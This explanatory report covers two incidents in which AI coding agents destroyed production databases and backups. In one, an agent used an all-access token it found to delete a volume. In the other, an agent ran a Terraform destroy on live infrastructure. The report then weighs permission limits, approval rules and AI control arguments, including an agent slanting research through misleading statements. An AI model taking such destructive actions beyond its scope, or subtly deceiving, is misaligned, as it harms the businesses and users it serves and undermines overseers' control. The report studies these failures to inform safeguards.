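PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when a login failed. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, guessing that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. In about nine seconds, it erased the company's live database and the backups attached to the volume.

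Railway, the hosting provider, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project or environment. Deletions made through Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours, so that customers could change their minds, but the older route the agent used deleted the volume at once. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and restored the data within half an hour of its chief executive speaking to the founder of PocketOS. By then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours.

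The table sets out how much the same command would probably have cost under different limits.

| Limit in place | Probable loss |
|---|---|
| Token valid only for the staging environment | None, because the command would have failed |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | A short outage |
| Off-site backups only (what happened) | About 30 hours of disruption |
| None of these | Three months of reservations, for good |

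Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. That protects against the deletion of a whole volume, but not against every deletion. Some weeks later another customer, posting as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help after a command inside a database had destroyed its contents. The answer was that Railway could not reverse individual database commands unless the customer had set up backups. (The post does not mention an AI agent.)

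The other case happened in February. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev (2026) describes moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the help of the coding agent Claude Code. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure according to a file that lists what exists. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put the new site in the same setup as an online course platform, against the agent's advice.

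The list was still on his old laptop, so Terraform began building everything a second time. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old list across, and the agent loaded it without his noticing. The agent then told Terraform to destroy everything on the list, which included the live platform and two and a half years of students' work. Fortune (2026) reported that a small setup mistake had caused the automation to mix up what was real and what was safe to delete.

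The same command deleted the database, which held 1,943,200 rows in one table alone, and its automatic daily backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had not known that this copy existed, so he was lucky that the loss was limited to a day.

Afterwards Grigorev set up backups outside Terraform's control and an automatic test that restores one every night. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and at AWS. The agent may no longer run commands or write files in this work. It drafts a plan, which he reads and carries out himself.

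Each agent made one bad decision, and the loss depended on what its permissions covered and where the surviving copy was. Neither outcome measures how often such agents err.

### What limits cost and what they miss

Grigorev's new routine gives up much of what the agent was for. Waghmare and Sufi measured a milder form of this loss by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, and counting how often a rule would have required approval for hard-to-undo actions. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one action in five. It would also have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify that action. A cruder rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, required approval almost as often in the harmless runs but caught only 18 of the 29 attacks. The first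 rule caught the other 11 only because it treated web pages as a possible route for leaking data. Nobody was there to answer the approval requests, so the replay does not show how much work the agents would have finished.

ASD's advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks has a similar drawback, since good work is often most valuable on the tasks with the most at stake.

Limiting the harm from each error does not limit the total either. Suppose a million cars with detector A each have 100 encounters a day, and the detector brakes needlessly in 1 encounter in 10,000. The resulting 10,000 needless stops a day together do as much harm as one missed pedestrian, and over a year they do as much as 18 collisions. This harm is easy to count, and the manufacturer can reduce it with an update. A long series of small changes that nobody understands well enough to object to is worse, because retraining corrects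 only what someone recognises as wrong. Buhl and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which an agent could slant its research over many papers with statements that are misleading but not false. Resetting the data centre between runs makes such a campaign harder to coordinate, and they also suggest looking for suspicious patterns across papers.

What counts as one error is less clear when a system has many copies. A fault in shared software can appear in a million cars on the same day, so even if the damage from each car is limited, the total across the fleet may be large.

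The limits may also weaken as systems improve. A speed cap of 25 km/h limits a car's energy however capable its software is, but permissions limit only which commands an agent can give, and a more capable agent may achieve more with the same commands. Buhl and colleagues list this as a challenge to their own argument, because the retraining that keeps the error rate low could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause a disaster. In the example, if Z fell from 5 to 2, the chance of disaster would rise from 0.4% to 26% per run with the same permissions and error rate. Their sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, and developers who relied on it would have to re-estimate Z as the system improved.
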